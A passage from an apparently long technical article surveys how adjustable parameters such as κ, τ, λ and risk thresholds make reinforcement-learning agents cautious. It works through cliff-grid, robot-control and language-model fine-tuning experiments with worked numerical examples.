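They set both ε and κ to 0.1 and tried a range of learning rates up to 1. They measured early performance as the average return over the first 100 episodes and 300 separate trials, and what they call converged performance as the average return over 100,000 episodes and 10 trials. Both averages include the effects of the agent's own random moves and the disturbances, so they measure how much reward the agent collects while learning, not how well its final policy works with exploration switched off.

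Returns were highest in the deterministic condition, lower in the random condition and lowest under attack. The κ methods earned the most over the first 100 episodes. Over 100,000 episodes they beat Q-learning and SARSA, but the paper claims only that they did at least as well as Expected SARSA. Their clear advantage over Expected SARSA is therefore limited to early learning. Klima reports the same results in the thesis, and both texts present them as curves with 95% confidence intervals, not in a table.

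The early advantage probably comes from how quickly the penalty for a fall spreads through the table. With a table of zeros and a learning rate of 0.5, the first fall from an edge cell lowers the entry for "down" to −50, while the others are still near zero. The next time the agent enters that cell, its value is −5 under Q(κ), −1.25 under Expected SARSA and 0 under Q-learning. The κ methods therefore start avoiding the edge after fewer falls.

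The early results under attack need careful interpretation because the attacker picks the action with the lowest value in the agent's own table. Before the first fall, that table contains no information about the cliff, so the attacker cannot target it, and the attacks become more dangerous as the agent learns. Each method also faces a slightly different attacker because each learns its own table. Attacks at a rate of 10% are much more frequent than the rare events that motivated the method, so the standard methods have many attacks to learn from.

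In the deterministic condition, the only risk comes from the agent's own exploration. The κ methods still beat Q-learning on the cliff grid because the Q-learning agent keeps exploring along the edge and falling off. κ was not designed to represent this risk, but it compensates for it. Expected SARSA accounts for the risk directly, so it is the fairest comparison. By the earlier estimates, Expected SARSA should take the middle route while Q(κ) takes the top one, and Expected SARSA should score about one point more per episode. That gap would be practically invisible on the cliff grid plot, where the vertical axis covers at least 200 points.

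In the random condition, Klima and colleagues kept the minimum in both κ rules, although their general formula allows for a random controller. The results therefore show that guarding against attacks also helps against random failures, at least compared with Q-learning and SARSA. They don't show how much better the rules would have done with the average instead of the minimum. Expected SARSA is again a strong competitor because it already allows for some random moves.

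Neither the 2019 paper nor the thesis specifies whether the agent records its intended action or the executed one after a disturbance, which affects how to interpret two of the three conditions. If it recorded executed actions, κ = 0.1 matched the true attack rate in the third condition. If it recorded intended actions, the κ methods assumed attacks on 19% of steps, and the correct value of κ would have been 0.

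Two clues suggest that the updates went to the entries for executed actions rather than chosen ones. Klima and colleagues describe the random or adversarial action as the one "taken". Q-learning also scored poorly, although it would have learned to avoid the edge if falls had been recorded in the entries for the actions it chose. This second clue is weak, because with a constant learning rate those entries would have swung widely after each attack, and that alone could have lowered its score.

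Expected SARSA's result could fit either case. If the agent recorded executed actions, Expected SARSA's value estimates would not have accounted for attacks, and it should have stayed on the middle route, scoring by a rough estimate more than ten points per episode below the κ methods on the cliff grid. If the agent recorded intended actions, Expected SARSA could have learned about the attacks from experience and matched the κ methods. Anyone who repeats the experiment should state which action the agent records and include a run with intended actions and κ = 0, to separate the benefit of κ from the benefit of having experienced the attacks.

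## Training neural-network controllers against a part-time adversary

Finding the minimum in the κ rule is easy in a table for the cliff grid, which has only four actions per cell. A robot controller usually chooses from a continuous range of actions. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers often use as a test task, has three motors, and the controller can set each to any torque between −1 and 1. Trying 21 settings per motor would mean comparing 9,261 combinations at every step, or about 38 billion for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors.

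DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, avoids this search by using two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes in the state and outputs one action, and the critic estimates the Q-value of any action in any state. Because the critic's estimate changes smoothly with the action, the algorithm can calculate which small change to the action would raise the estimate and adjust the actor to make that change. Tessler and colleagues added a third network, the adversary, which learns in the same way but outputs actions that lower the critic's estimate. The actor's action replaces the maximum in the κ rule, and the adversary's replaces the minimum.

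### The training loop

At each step of training, the program does the following:

1. It carries out the actor's action with probability 1 − κ and the adversary's action otherwise, usually with some exploration noise added.
2. It stores the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state in a memory of past experience.
3. It draws samples from this memory and updates the actor and the critic N times.
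4. It updates the adversary once.

The actor and the adversary share one critic, whose learning target is:

r + γ [ (1 − κ) Q(s′, a) + κ Q(s′, b) ]

Here a is the action the actor would choose in the next state, and b is the adversary's choice. Suppose the reward is 3, γ is 0.99, and the critic values a at 200 and b at 120. Ordinary DDPG would use a target of 201, but with κ = 0.1 the target is 193.08.

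Because the memory stores executed actions, the critic does not count attacks twice. As in Q(κ), the actor's update accounts only for later attacks, here through the critic.

Policy iteration includes a step that finds the agent's best policy against a fixed adversary. Neural networks cannot do this exactly, so the N updates approximate it. Tessler and colleagues based the loop on a softened form of policy iteration, in which the adversary moves only a fraction η of the way to its new policy in each round. With exact values, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − η + γη. For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, this bound is 0.999, compared with 0.99 for a full update, so progress is slower. They expect the softened form to be less sensitive to errors, but they have no convergence proof for neural networks and describe the method as a heuristic.

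Using networks also makes κ a less exact measure of danger, because an adversary network may choose an action that is only somewhat harmful, while a tabular adversary always finds the worst one. At the same κ, a controller trained against a poorly trained adversary is therefore less cautious than one trained against a well-trained adversary.

### Frequency and strength

In Tessler and colleagues' blended version, κ sets the strength of the disturbance instead of its frequency. The robot carries out (1 − κ)a + κb at every step, and the critic's target uses the value of this blended action.

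Suppose a robot has one motor, the actor outputs 0.5, the adversary outputs −1, and κ is 0.1. In the replacement version, the motor receives 0.5 on 90% of steps and −1 on the other 10%. In the blended version, it receives 0.35 on every step. The average is 0.35 in both cases, but the agent has to protect itself differently. Under blending, the agent can output about 0.67 so that the motor receives 0.5, although the motor can never receive more than 0.8 while the adversary outputs −1. Under replacement, the agent's output has no effect during an attack, so it has to keep the robot in positions from which it can recover after a bad step.

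Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as the effect of a heavier body. A designer would therefore choose blending if they expect a motor to weaken gradually, and replacement if they expect brief intrusions.

### The 2019 experiments on Hopper

Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper, a task that rewards moving forward without falling over. They tried κ values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 actor updates per adversary update. They also compared training without exploration noise, with noise added to the actions, and with noise added to the network's parameters. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes.

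These tests changed the robot's body mass from its training value, with no adversary present, to measure how well each policy coped with an inaccurate model of the robot. The baseline was ordinary DDPG with parameter noise, the form of DDPG that the researchers had found worked best.

The replacement version performed best with κ between 0.1 and 0.15. For this version, Tessler and colleagues chose ten actor updates per adversary update and κ = 0.1, because a larger κ gives the adversary more control. The blended version's results showed no clear pattern and could change radically with slight changes in its settings. For that version, they chose one actor update per adversary update and κ = 0.1.

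The peak is a rough estimate because it comes from only five values of κ and five seeds. The researchers also chose their settings using results on Hopper, so the lead over the baseline there is probably somewhat inflated.

The replacement version beat the baseline even without exploration noise, so the adversary provided enough exploration by itself. A full Hopper episode lasts 1,000 steps, and at κ = 0.1 the adversary controls about 100 of them. Its actions probably bring the robot close to falling much more often than small random noise would, which gives the actor practice recovering.

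Another experiment reversed the ratio of updates, so that the adversary learned faster than the actor. In theory, the replacement version should reach the same final policy either way, but performance dropped. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the actor had too few updates, or that the stronger adversary pushed it towards a poor solution early on. Under either explanation, the best κ depends on how the designer trains the adversary, so a value of 0.1 found with one ratio may be wrong for another.

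### Other robots and the inverted pendulum

Tessler and colleagues then used the settings from Hopper on other simulated robots without further tuning. They varied the body mass again and also simulated random failures by replacing the chosen action with random noise at a range of rates. Both versions beat the baseline on most of the robots, with and without disturbances. The replacement version, which had been better on Hopper, was not better on every robot.

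On the inverted pendulum, the replacement version did worse than ordinary DDPG. The task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen on Hopper may not suit every task, and that an adversary that is too strong may prevent the agent from balancing the pole at all.

The second explanation is plausible because a pole is always close to falling, whereas a cautious agent on the cliff grid can walk further from the edge. At κ = 0.1, the adversary also gets three or more steps in a row about once per 1,000 steps. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) explain that if disturbances make a task impossible, the agent loses the reward signal it needs to improve. A designer who sees poor results at a high κ should therefore check whether the agent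 learned the task at all before attributing the results to caution.

### Why κ above zero helped when nothing attacked

If κ is a forecast of the attack rate, the best setting for Hopper should have been κ = 0, because the tests included no attacks. The best setting was actually at least 0.1.

The change in body mass partly explains the result, because the argument for matching assumes that the robot is the same in training and in use. But the set of worlds that κ defines for the replacement version also excludes this change, because the same torque has a slightly different effect on a heavier robot at every step. The blended version should suit a change in mass better, but it was less reliable than the replacement version on Hopper. The change in mass also cannot explain why training with an adversary improved performance on most robots when nothing had changed between training and use.

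Tessler and colleagues suggest that robustness to changed actions acts as implicit regularization. Regularization is anything that discourages a model from fitting its training conditions too closely, such as a penalty on large network weights. Without it, a controller might learn a gait that works only with one exact mass and timing, or exploit errors in the critic. κ could help with both because it lowers the value of states where one wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

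To test this explanation, they kept κ in the learning rule but let the actor choose every action during training. The blended version kept most of its improvement, and letting the adversary act added only a little stability. The replacement version needed both the adversary's actions and the changed rule to improve.

Regularization through the learning rule is therefore a good explanation for the blended version but an incomplete one for the replacement version, which also needed the experience that the adversary provided. A run with the adversary acting but κ = 0 in the critic's target would show how much the changed rule contributes. The distinction matters for safe exploration because the replacement version gets its benefit by letting an adversary control a tenth of the robot's steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real machine.

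*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) provides evidence that this kind of benefit does not require an adversary. Maximum-entropy methods add a reward bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. The paper compares one such method with both of Tessler's versions on the same changed-mass tasks, using five seeds and 30 test episodes per policy. With a large bonus, the simpler maximum-entropy method was "at least competitive, if not better".

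The paper's explanation is that the bonus leads the agent to learn several ways of doing a task, so some still work when conditions change. In one test, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most harmful change to the hole's position. An ordinary agent always took the same route, while the maximum-entropy agent used many. Both succeeded when the hole moved slightly, but only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded when the hole moved 1.5 or 2 centimeters.

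This fits the regularization explanation, but exploration could also be the cause, because the bonus makes the agent try more actions during training. The best κ on Hopper is therefore better understood as a tuned training setting than as an estimate of any attack rate.

### A method without an adversary network

Tessler's two versions are still standard reference points. The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* lists them among the adversarial training methods for robot control. Like many of the other methods listed, they have been tested in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

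In 2025, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* replaced the adversary network with a second critic. The first critic estimates the return without disturbances, and the second estimates it under the worst disturbance within a size limit at every later time step. To find that disturbance, the algorithm starts from the actor's action and takes several small steps in the direction that lowers the second critic's estimate, staying within the limit.

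The designer sets two numbers, both fixed during training. The first limits the attacker's disturbance and was between 0.1 and 0.3 in the experiments. The second, between 0.4 and 0.6, sets how much the actor's update depends on the ordinary critic. Using two numbers separates two roles that κ combines: describing the threat and setting how much performance the designer will give up to guard against it. When the two critics' updates to the actor conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each.

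During training, the robot carries out only its own actions plus exploration noise. As in Q(κ), the attacks exist only in the learning target, so this method could be safer to train on a real robot than Tessler's replacement version.

The paper applies the method to TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses the lower of two critics' estimates to avoid overestimating values. The table compares the result with ordinary TD3 and with the higher score from Tessler's two versions in each case. Each cell gives the average return without disturbances, then the return under the strongest of the four kinds of disturbance tested. The researchers trained every method with at least ten seeds.

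| Robot | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | TD3 with the second critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

Without disturbances, Tessler's versions scored below ordinary TD3 on all four robots. In 2019 they had usually beaten the ordinary algorithm, which was then DDPG. If the new runs also built Tessler's versions on DDPG, part of the gap comes from DDPG being weaker than TD3. Alternatively, κ may have partly made up for DDPG's tendency to overestimate values, which TD3 already reduces. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the scores are so low that the agents probably never learned the task properly.

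Under the strongest attack, Tessler's versions beat TD3 on Walker2d and Hopper but not on the other two robots. Every disturbance in these tests was a small change added to each action, which is the type the new method trains against. The tests therefore do not show how the methods would rank if an attacker replaced whole actions.

The new method also beat ordinary TD3 when nothing interfered, so the puzzle from 2019 reappears with a stronger algorithm. But much of this advantage depended on how the algorithm combined its two critics. Without the step that removes conflicts between them, it scored 5,587 on Ant and 3,073 on Hopper, about the same as ordinary TD3.

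In a separate test on Walker2d, the researchers trained policies with different disturbance limits and attacked them all with a limit of 0.2. Training limits between 0.20 and 0.25, close to the limit used in the attacks, worked best overall. Smaller limits did better against weak attacks and larger limits against strong ones.

### Adding disturbances after training on recorded data

Some robots learn first from recorded data, which avoids risky trial and error. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and Kera, 2024) found that policies trained this way are more vulnerable to disturbed motor commands than policies trained by trial and error. The recordings contain few examples of what happens after a disturbance, and the training methods discourage actions outside the recordings.

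Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, therefore added a second stage, in which the robot practices with disturbances in a simulator for a million steps. A disturbance scales each motor command up or down by as much as 30%, or 50% for Ant. Its pattern stays the same within an episode, but it occurs on only some of the steps, with probability 0.5 per step for Hopper and 0.1 for HalfCheetah and Ant. Frequency and strength are set separately. They searched in advance for disturbances that harmed the original policy, rather than training an adversary network to produce them.

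They then tested each policy with disturbances on every step. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. Each cell gives the score without disturbances, then the score with them, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| From scratch, with attacks | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
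| Recorded data, then undisturbed practice | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
| Recorded data, then random disturbances | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Recorded data, then attacks | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

For all three robots, training under attack gave the best protection against attacks. On Ant, attacking the controller on only 10% of training steps raised its score under constant attack to 91.6, from 32.9 with undisturbed training. Training attacks therefore helped even when they were less frequent than the attacks at test time.

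When Ayabe and colleagues steadily raised the frequency of attacks during the second stage of training, a higher final frequency improved scores under attack but lowered them without disturbances. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) describes a similar trade-off and adjusts the strength of the disturbances during training to address it.

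The results with random disturbances are relevant to the puzzle from 2019. In undisturbed tests, policies trained with random disturbances beat those trained without disturbances on all three robots, by 14.0 points on Hopper, 1.0 on HalfCheetah and 6.5 on Ant. The HalfCheetah difference is small given that there were only five runs. Policies trained against an adversary beat those trained without disturbances only on Ant. Some disturbance in training can therefore improve ordinary performance, even if it doesn't come from an adversary.

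These gains also did not require κ in the learning rule. Ayabe and colleagues recorded the action the policy intended, so the critic learned the effects of disturbances from experience and used the ordinary TD3 target. This works in a simulator, where the designer can choose how often attacks occur, but it would work much less well on a real robot that is rarely attacked.

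## Other parameters that set how cautiously an agent acts

Other methods, each with its own adjustable parameter, make an agent cautious without assuming that anyone interferes with its actions. Some change how the agent scores good and bad outcomes, some limit the harm it may cause, and some make it allow for errors in its model of the world.

We can compare these parameters on a choice between two routes. Route A gives a return of −13, but 2% of the time it ends in a fall, which lowers the return to −113. Route B always gives −17. Route A's average return is −15, so an agent that considers only averages takes A.

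### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst outcomes. The designer chooses the tail fraction τ, between 0 and 1, which sets how many of them to count:

CVaR(C) = min over w of { w + E[ max(C − w, 0) ] / τ }

Here C is the total cost of an episode, E is the average over episodes, and the best w is the cost at which the tail begins. CVaR equals the average cost when τ = 1 and approaches the worst possible cost as τ approaches 0.

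For route A with τ = 0.1, the best w is 13, and the formula gives 13 + 0.02 × 100 / 0.1 = 33. The worst tenth of episodes is the 2% that end in a fall plus another 8% that cost 13. Since 33 is more than B's 17, the agent takes B. It would take A at any τ above 0.5.

CVaR is harder to use when the agent makes several decisions in a row, because the best action can depend on what has already happened, even when the available routes are the same. Suppose a tenth of all episodes begin with a breakdown that adds 200 to the cost, and the agent then chooses between A and B. With τ = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes are those with a breakdown. An agent planning from the start should take A after a breakdown, because A has the lower average cost there. It should also take A if there is no breakdown, because even a fall would not put that episode among the worst tenth. But if the agent recalculates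 CVaR after avoiding the breakdown, it will switch to B.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) deals with this by adding a running risk level to the agent's state. In the example, the level rises from 0.1 to 1 after a breakdown, so the agent minimizes its average cost and takes A. Without a breakdown, the level drops to 0, and the agent takes B to guard against the worst possible cost. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that guarding against the worst cost here is needlessly conservative. It proposes minimizing the average cost instead, which leaves the overall CVaR as good as before.

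Chow and colleagues also claimed that their algorithm finds the best policy for every τ at once, and many later papers relied on this claim. Hau, Delage and colleagues disproved it in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), using a task with only one decision. The algorithm can compute a better CVaR than any policy can achieve, however finely the designer divides the risk levels, which is dangerous because it makes the agent seem safer than it is.

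Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that a better algorithm of the same kind could not fully solve the problem. They describe a task in which no single policy based on the running risk level is best for every starting τ, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution. Hau and colleagues note that this result does not affect methods that track the total reward so far instead of a risk level. But those methods are slow because they must learn a value for every possible running total.

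### The exponent in exponential utility

CVaR treats every outcome in the tail equally and ignores the rest. Exponential utility counts every outcome but gives more weight to expensive ones. With exponent λ, the agent scores a route as follows:

score = (1/λ) log E[ e^(λC) ]

The score is a certainty equivalent, the fixed cost that the agent would treat as equally bad as the uncertain cost it faces. As λ approaches 0, the score approaches the average cost.

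| λ | Score of route A | Score of route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 15.0 | 17 | A |
| 0.01 | 16.4 | 17 | A |
| 0.02 | 19.0 | 17 | B |
| 0.05 | 40.5 | 17 | B |
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 17 | B |

The agent switches from route A to route B at λ = 0.013. For small λ, the score is close to the average plus λ/2 times the variance, so people often describe the exponent as a penalty on variance. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, warn that this approximation leaves out much of what makes an agent risk-averse. Route A has a variance of 196, so at λ = 0.02 the approximation gives it a score of 16.96 and the agent would still take A, but its exact score is 19.0, which favors B.

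The effect of a given exponent λ depends on the units of cost. If the designer switches from dollars to cents, λ has to be 100 times smaller to keep the agent's choices the same, while τ and κ don't change. This is one reason why exponential utility, unlike CVaR, is not a coherent risk measure, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The meaning of the exponent's sign also varies between papers. A positive exponent makes the agent avoid risk in that paper but seek risk in *Beyond Expectation*.

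Exponential utility handles sequences of decisions better than CVaR, at least without discounting. An earlier breakdown multiplies e^(λC) by the same factor for both routes, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that, without discounting, the Q-values satisfy a step-by-step equation like the one in ordinary Q-learning, and a policy that is best from the start is also best for every later part of the task.

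Discounting breaks this property. Multiplying later costs by the discount factor γ has the same effect as multiplying the exponent λ by it. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.02, the effective exponent after ten steps is about 0.007, so an agent that would take B at the start would take A if it faced the same choice ten steps later. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) points out that finding the best value for one exponent requires the best values for infinitely many others, and that the best policy may change over time.

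Jonnalagadda and colleagues avoid this by using the same exponent at every step. They prove that this version has a single solution for each exponent, but it no longer gives exactly the exponential utility of the total return. The difference shrinks as the exponent approaches 0.

Learning from samples is also difficult. In ten trips along route A, the agent has an 82% chance of seeing no fall, and its estimate is then 13 at any exponent. When falls do appear, the exponentials can be too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. With λ = 0.1, for example, a cost of 1,000 gives e^100. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) identifies the same instability in a standard training loss, where it worsens as the values get larger.

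The algorithm in *Beyond Expectation* replaces the exponential with an estimate based on a learned model of the next state. Jonnalagadda and colleagues report that it is competitive with established methods on small tasks and on continuous control. But they show that once the learned model is accurate, the algorithm's value estimates equal those of ordinary reinforcement learning plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. This term is the same for a 2% chance of a fall as for a 2% chance of finding a coin, because it doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good or bad.

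### Giving more weight to bad surprises

Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a rule in 2002 that avoids exponentials. It changes the size of each update according to whether the result was better or worse than expected. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the rule to model how people learn, gives it in this form:

V ← V + η₊ δ if δ ≥ 0, and V ← V + η₋ δ if δ < 0

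The agent learns from good and bad surprises at separate rates, η₊ and η₋. The surprise δ is the observed result minus V, the current estimate of the reward. The agent is cautious when η₋ is larger than η₊.

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that such an agent's estimate settles on a quantity called an expectile, the point where the weighted good and bad surprises balance. For route A, the estimated cost V has to satisfy:

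η₋ × 0.02 × (113 − V) = η₊ × 0.98 × (V − 13)

If bad surprises have twice the weight of good ones, the estimate is 16.9 and the agent takes A. With three times the weight, the estimate is 18.8 and the agent takes B. The agent switches from A to B at a ratio of 2.04, where it values route A as if the chance of a fall were 4% instead of 2%. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a more general version, which applies a utility function to each surprise, and explains that this in effect changes the probabilities of the next states.

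Because the rule applies at every step, the result depends on whether a danger unfolds in one step or several. Suppose the agent slips on 20% of its trips along route A, and a tenth of those slips end in a fall. The chance of a fall is still 2%, but the agent now overweights two bad surprises, the slip and then the fall. With a ratio of 2, its estimate rises from 16.9 to 19.1, so it switches to B. Exponential utility without discounting gives the same score whether or not a slip comes before the fall.

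A large η₋ also makes the estimate unstable. If η₊ is 0.1 and η₋ is 0.2, one fall lowers the estimated value of A by about 19 points, although the two routes differ by only two points on average. In an environment without randomness, the ratio of η₋ to η₊ has no effect once the agent has finished learning and stopped exploring, because there are no prediction errors left to weight. On the original cliff grid, such an agent would walk along the edge at any ratio.

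### Limits on accidents

So far, each number has set how much a fall counts against a route. A constrained problem instead keeps safety separate from reward. The agent receives a second signal, the safety cost, and solves this problem:

maximize E[return] subject to E[safety cost] ≤ d

The limit d is the highest average safety cost per episode that the designer will accept. If each fall has a safety cost of 1, a limit of 0.05 allows route A, which falls 2% of the time. A limit of 0.01 forces the agent to take B if it must always use the same route. If it may choose at random, it can take A half the time, so that it falls in exactly 1% of episodes and has an average travel cost of 16 instead of 17. A designer who doesn't want the agent to choose randomly between a dangerous route and a safe one has to rule that out explicitly.

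Many algorithms enforce the limit by subtracting a weighted safety cost from the reward. They raise the weight when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is below the limit. In this example, the two routes are equally good when each fall has a weight of 100. The designer doesn't need to know this weight in advance, which is useful because it is usually easier to say how many accidents are acceptable than how many points an accident is worth.

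But an average can hide how severe the harm is. An average limit of 5 unsafe steps per episode allows 5 in every episode, or 50 in one episode out of ten. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limits the CVaR of the safety cost instead of its average. Yang's algorithm, WCSAC, must estimate the whole distribution of safety costs. Yang found that a simple bell-curve estimate may understate the safety cost, while a more flexible estimate makes the agent more cautious.

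Setting a limit does not guarantee that the agent will stay within it. Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms, with a limit of 5, on four versions of a task in which the agent tries to reach the center of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. The final policies exceeded the limit on average in 9 of the 20 combinations. Agents trained with one algorithm, TRPO-Lag, went straight through the zone in three versions. WCSAC met the limit in all four.

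But WCSAC was not safe while it was learning. On the hardest version, its longest unsafe stretches in the middle third of training took up 57% of an episode, compared with 19% for TRPO-Lag. By the end of training, WCSAC was the safer of the two, with a final safety cost of 0.01 compared with 9.00 for TRPO-Lag.

### The risk threshold of a shield

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks the action if it is too dangerous. One common form allows action a in state s only if:

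P(accident within h steps | s, a) ≤ δ

The designer chooses the number of steps h to look ahead and the threshold δ, which here is a probability, not a surprise. The designer also usually assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the action being checked. If the agent picks its whole route in one decision, a 1% threshold blocks route A and a 5% threshold allows it. An agent with an average limit could take A half the time, but the 1% threshold rules this out because the shield checks each decision separately.

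A shield that checks only one step ahead can miss risk that builds up over many steps. Suppose the 2% risk on route A is spread evenly over ten cells, so that each move has about a 0.2% chance of a fall. With a threshold of 1%, the shield blocks none of these moves, and the agent still falls on 2% of its trips. To catch this risk, the shield has to check further ahead or use a much lower threshold.

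A shield can prevent accidents from the first step of training, which the other methods described so far cannot do by changing the agent's values alone. But it needs a model of the risks before the agent has experienced them. If the model gives route A a 0.5% chance of a fall, a 1% threshold lets the agent take it, even if the true chance is much higher. The robust shields mentioned earlier guard against such errors by using a set of models. A wider set gives more protection but blocks more actions, so the designer has to choose the width of the set as well as the threshold. The designer also has to decide what happens when the risk of every available action is above the threshold.

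### Pessimism about the agent's own model

An agent can be cautious because it doesn't know how likely different outcomes are. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* plans for the worst case among its most credible models. The designer sets β, the share of the agent's belief that these models must together cover.

Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to a model in which route A has a 2% chance of a fall, and 10% to a model in which that chance is 20%. With β = 0.8, the agent only has to consider the first model, so it takes A. With β = 0.95, it also has to consider the second model, under which A has an expected cost of 33, so it takes B.

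After four safe trips along route A, the agent would be just over 95% sure of the first model, and it would then take A even with β = 0.95. But a pessimistic agent never makes those trips by itself. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe, who sometimes acts in the agent's place. The agent asks for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own performance. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero.

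Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event in a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and c w is its initial belief in a second model, which matches the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. No evidence from before the event can distinguish the two models, so the second stays credible as long as the first does. If β is high enough, the agent always plans for the second model and so avoids the event. This works even if the designer cannot describe the event.

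The guarantee requires an extreme setting of β. If c w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999, and β = 0.95 guarantees nothing. The agent can start with a higher w if the mentor controls it for a while first. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that the method is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models.

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) built a practical version for agents that are unsure about rewards. They train many neural networks to predict the reward, each from a different random start. The predictions are similar on familiar inputs and tend to differ on new ones. The algorithm repeatedly draws N networks at random and improves the policy against the average of the k least favorable predictions. A lower k/N makes the agent more cautious. As N grows, this approaches CVaR with τ = k/N, where the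 tail is taken over the agent's beliefs about rewards rather than over chance outcomes.

In one test, Mohammedalamen and colleagues gave the agent 1 point for naming a handwritten digit correctly and 0.25 for asking for help. They then showed it pictures of clothing, which it had never seen. With k = 1 and N = 20, it asked for help on 89% of these pictures when it prepared a policy for each one separately, but on only 29% when it prepared one policy for all of them. It rarely asked for help with digits. An ordinary agent asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures.

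The agent also needed enough ordinary experience before it could be cautious. With only 1% of the training images, lowering k/N had no useful effect, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help always brings a small reward. The method assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state. It has worked only in small tasks so far, including a driving game in which more cautious agents drove more slowly when obstacles first appeared on the road.

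### Changing the caution level after training

Most of these methods require retraining the agent to change its level of caution. The designer can avoid this by giving the policy the level as an input and varying it during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with τ for small language models that learn from a reward model trained on human preferences. Training concentrates on the worst responses to each prompt when τ is low and on typical ones when τ is high.

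A single model was trained at τ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at values in between. The table gives the average safety score of the lowest-scoring fraction τ of responses, where higher is safer. The scores varied by about 0.2 between training runs.

| Model | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model trained for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
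| One model with τ as an input | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| One model trained only at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One model trained only at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Original model with τ in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

The adjustable model nearly matched separate models at every level, with about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a single fixed model. An untrained model did poorly when told in words how cautious to be. Even with training, putting τ in the prompt was less reliable than building it into the model's parameters.

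However, the model trained only at 0.1 did almost as well at every level. Turning caution down gained little on this task, so the results are stronger evidence that the control works than that it is needed. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the adjustable model scored 0.90 at τ = 0.8 and the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79, but scores varied too much between runs for the difference to be certain. All these scores come from automated judges, and Liu, Wu and colleagues say that human evaluation would be a valuable check.

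This success is consistent with Godbout and Durand's proof, which covers policies that see only the current state and the running risk level. A policy that also knows the τ chosen at the start can act as a different policy for each τ. The language model's task is also easier because the model gets one score for a whole response and doesn't have to update its risk level along the way.

### Translating one number into another

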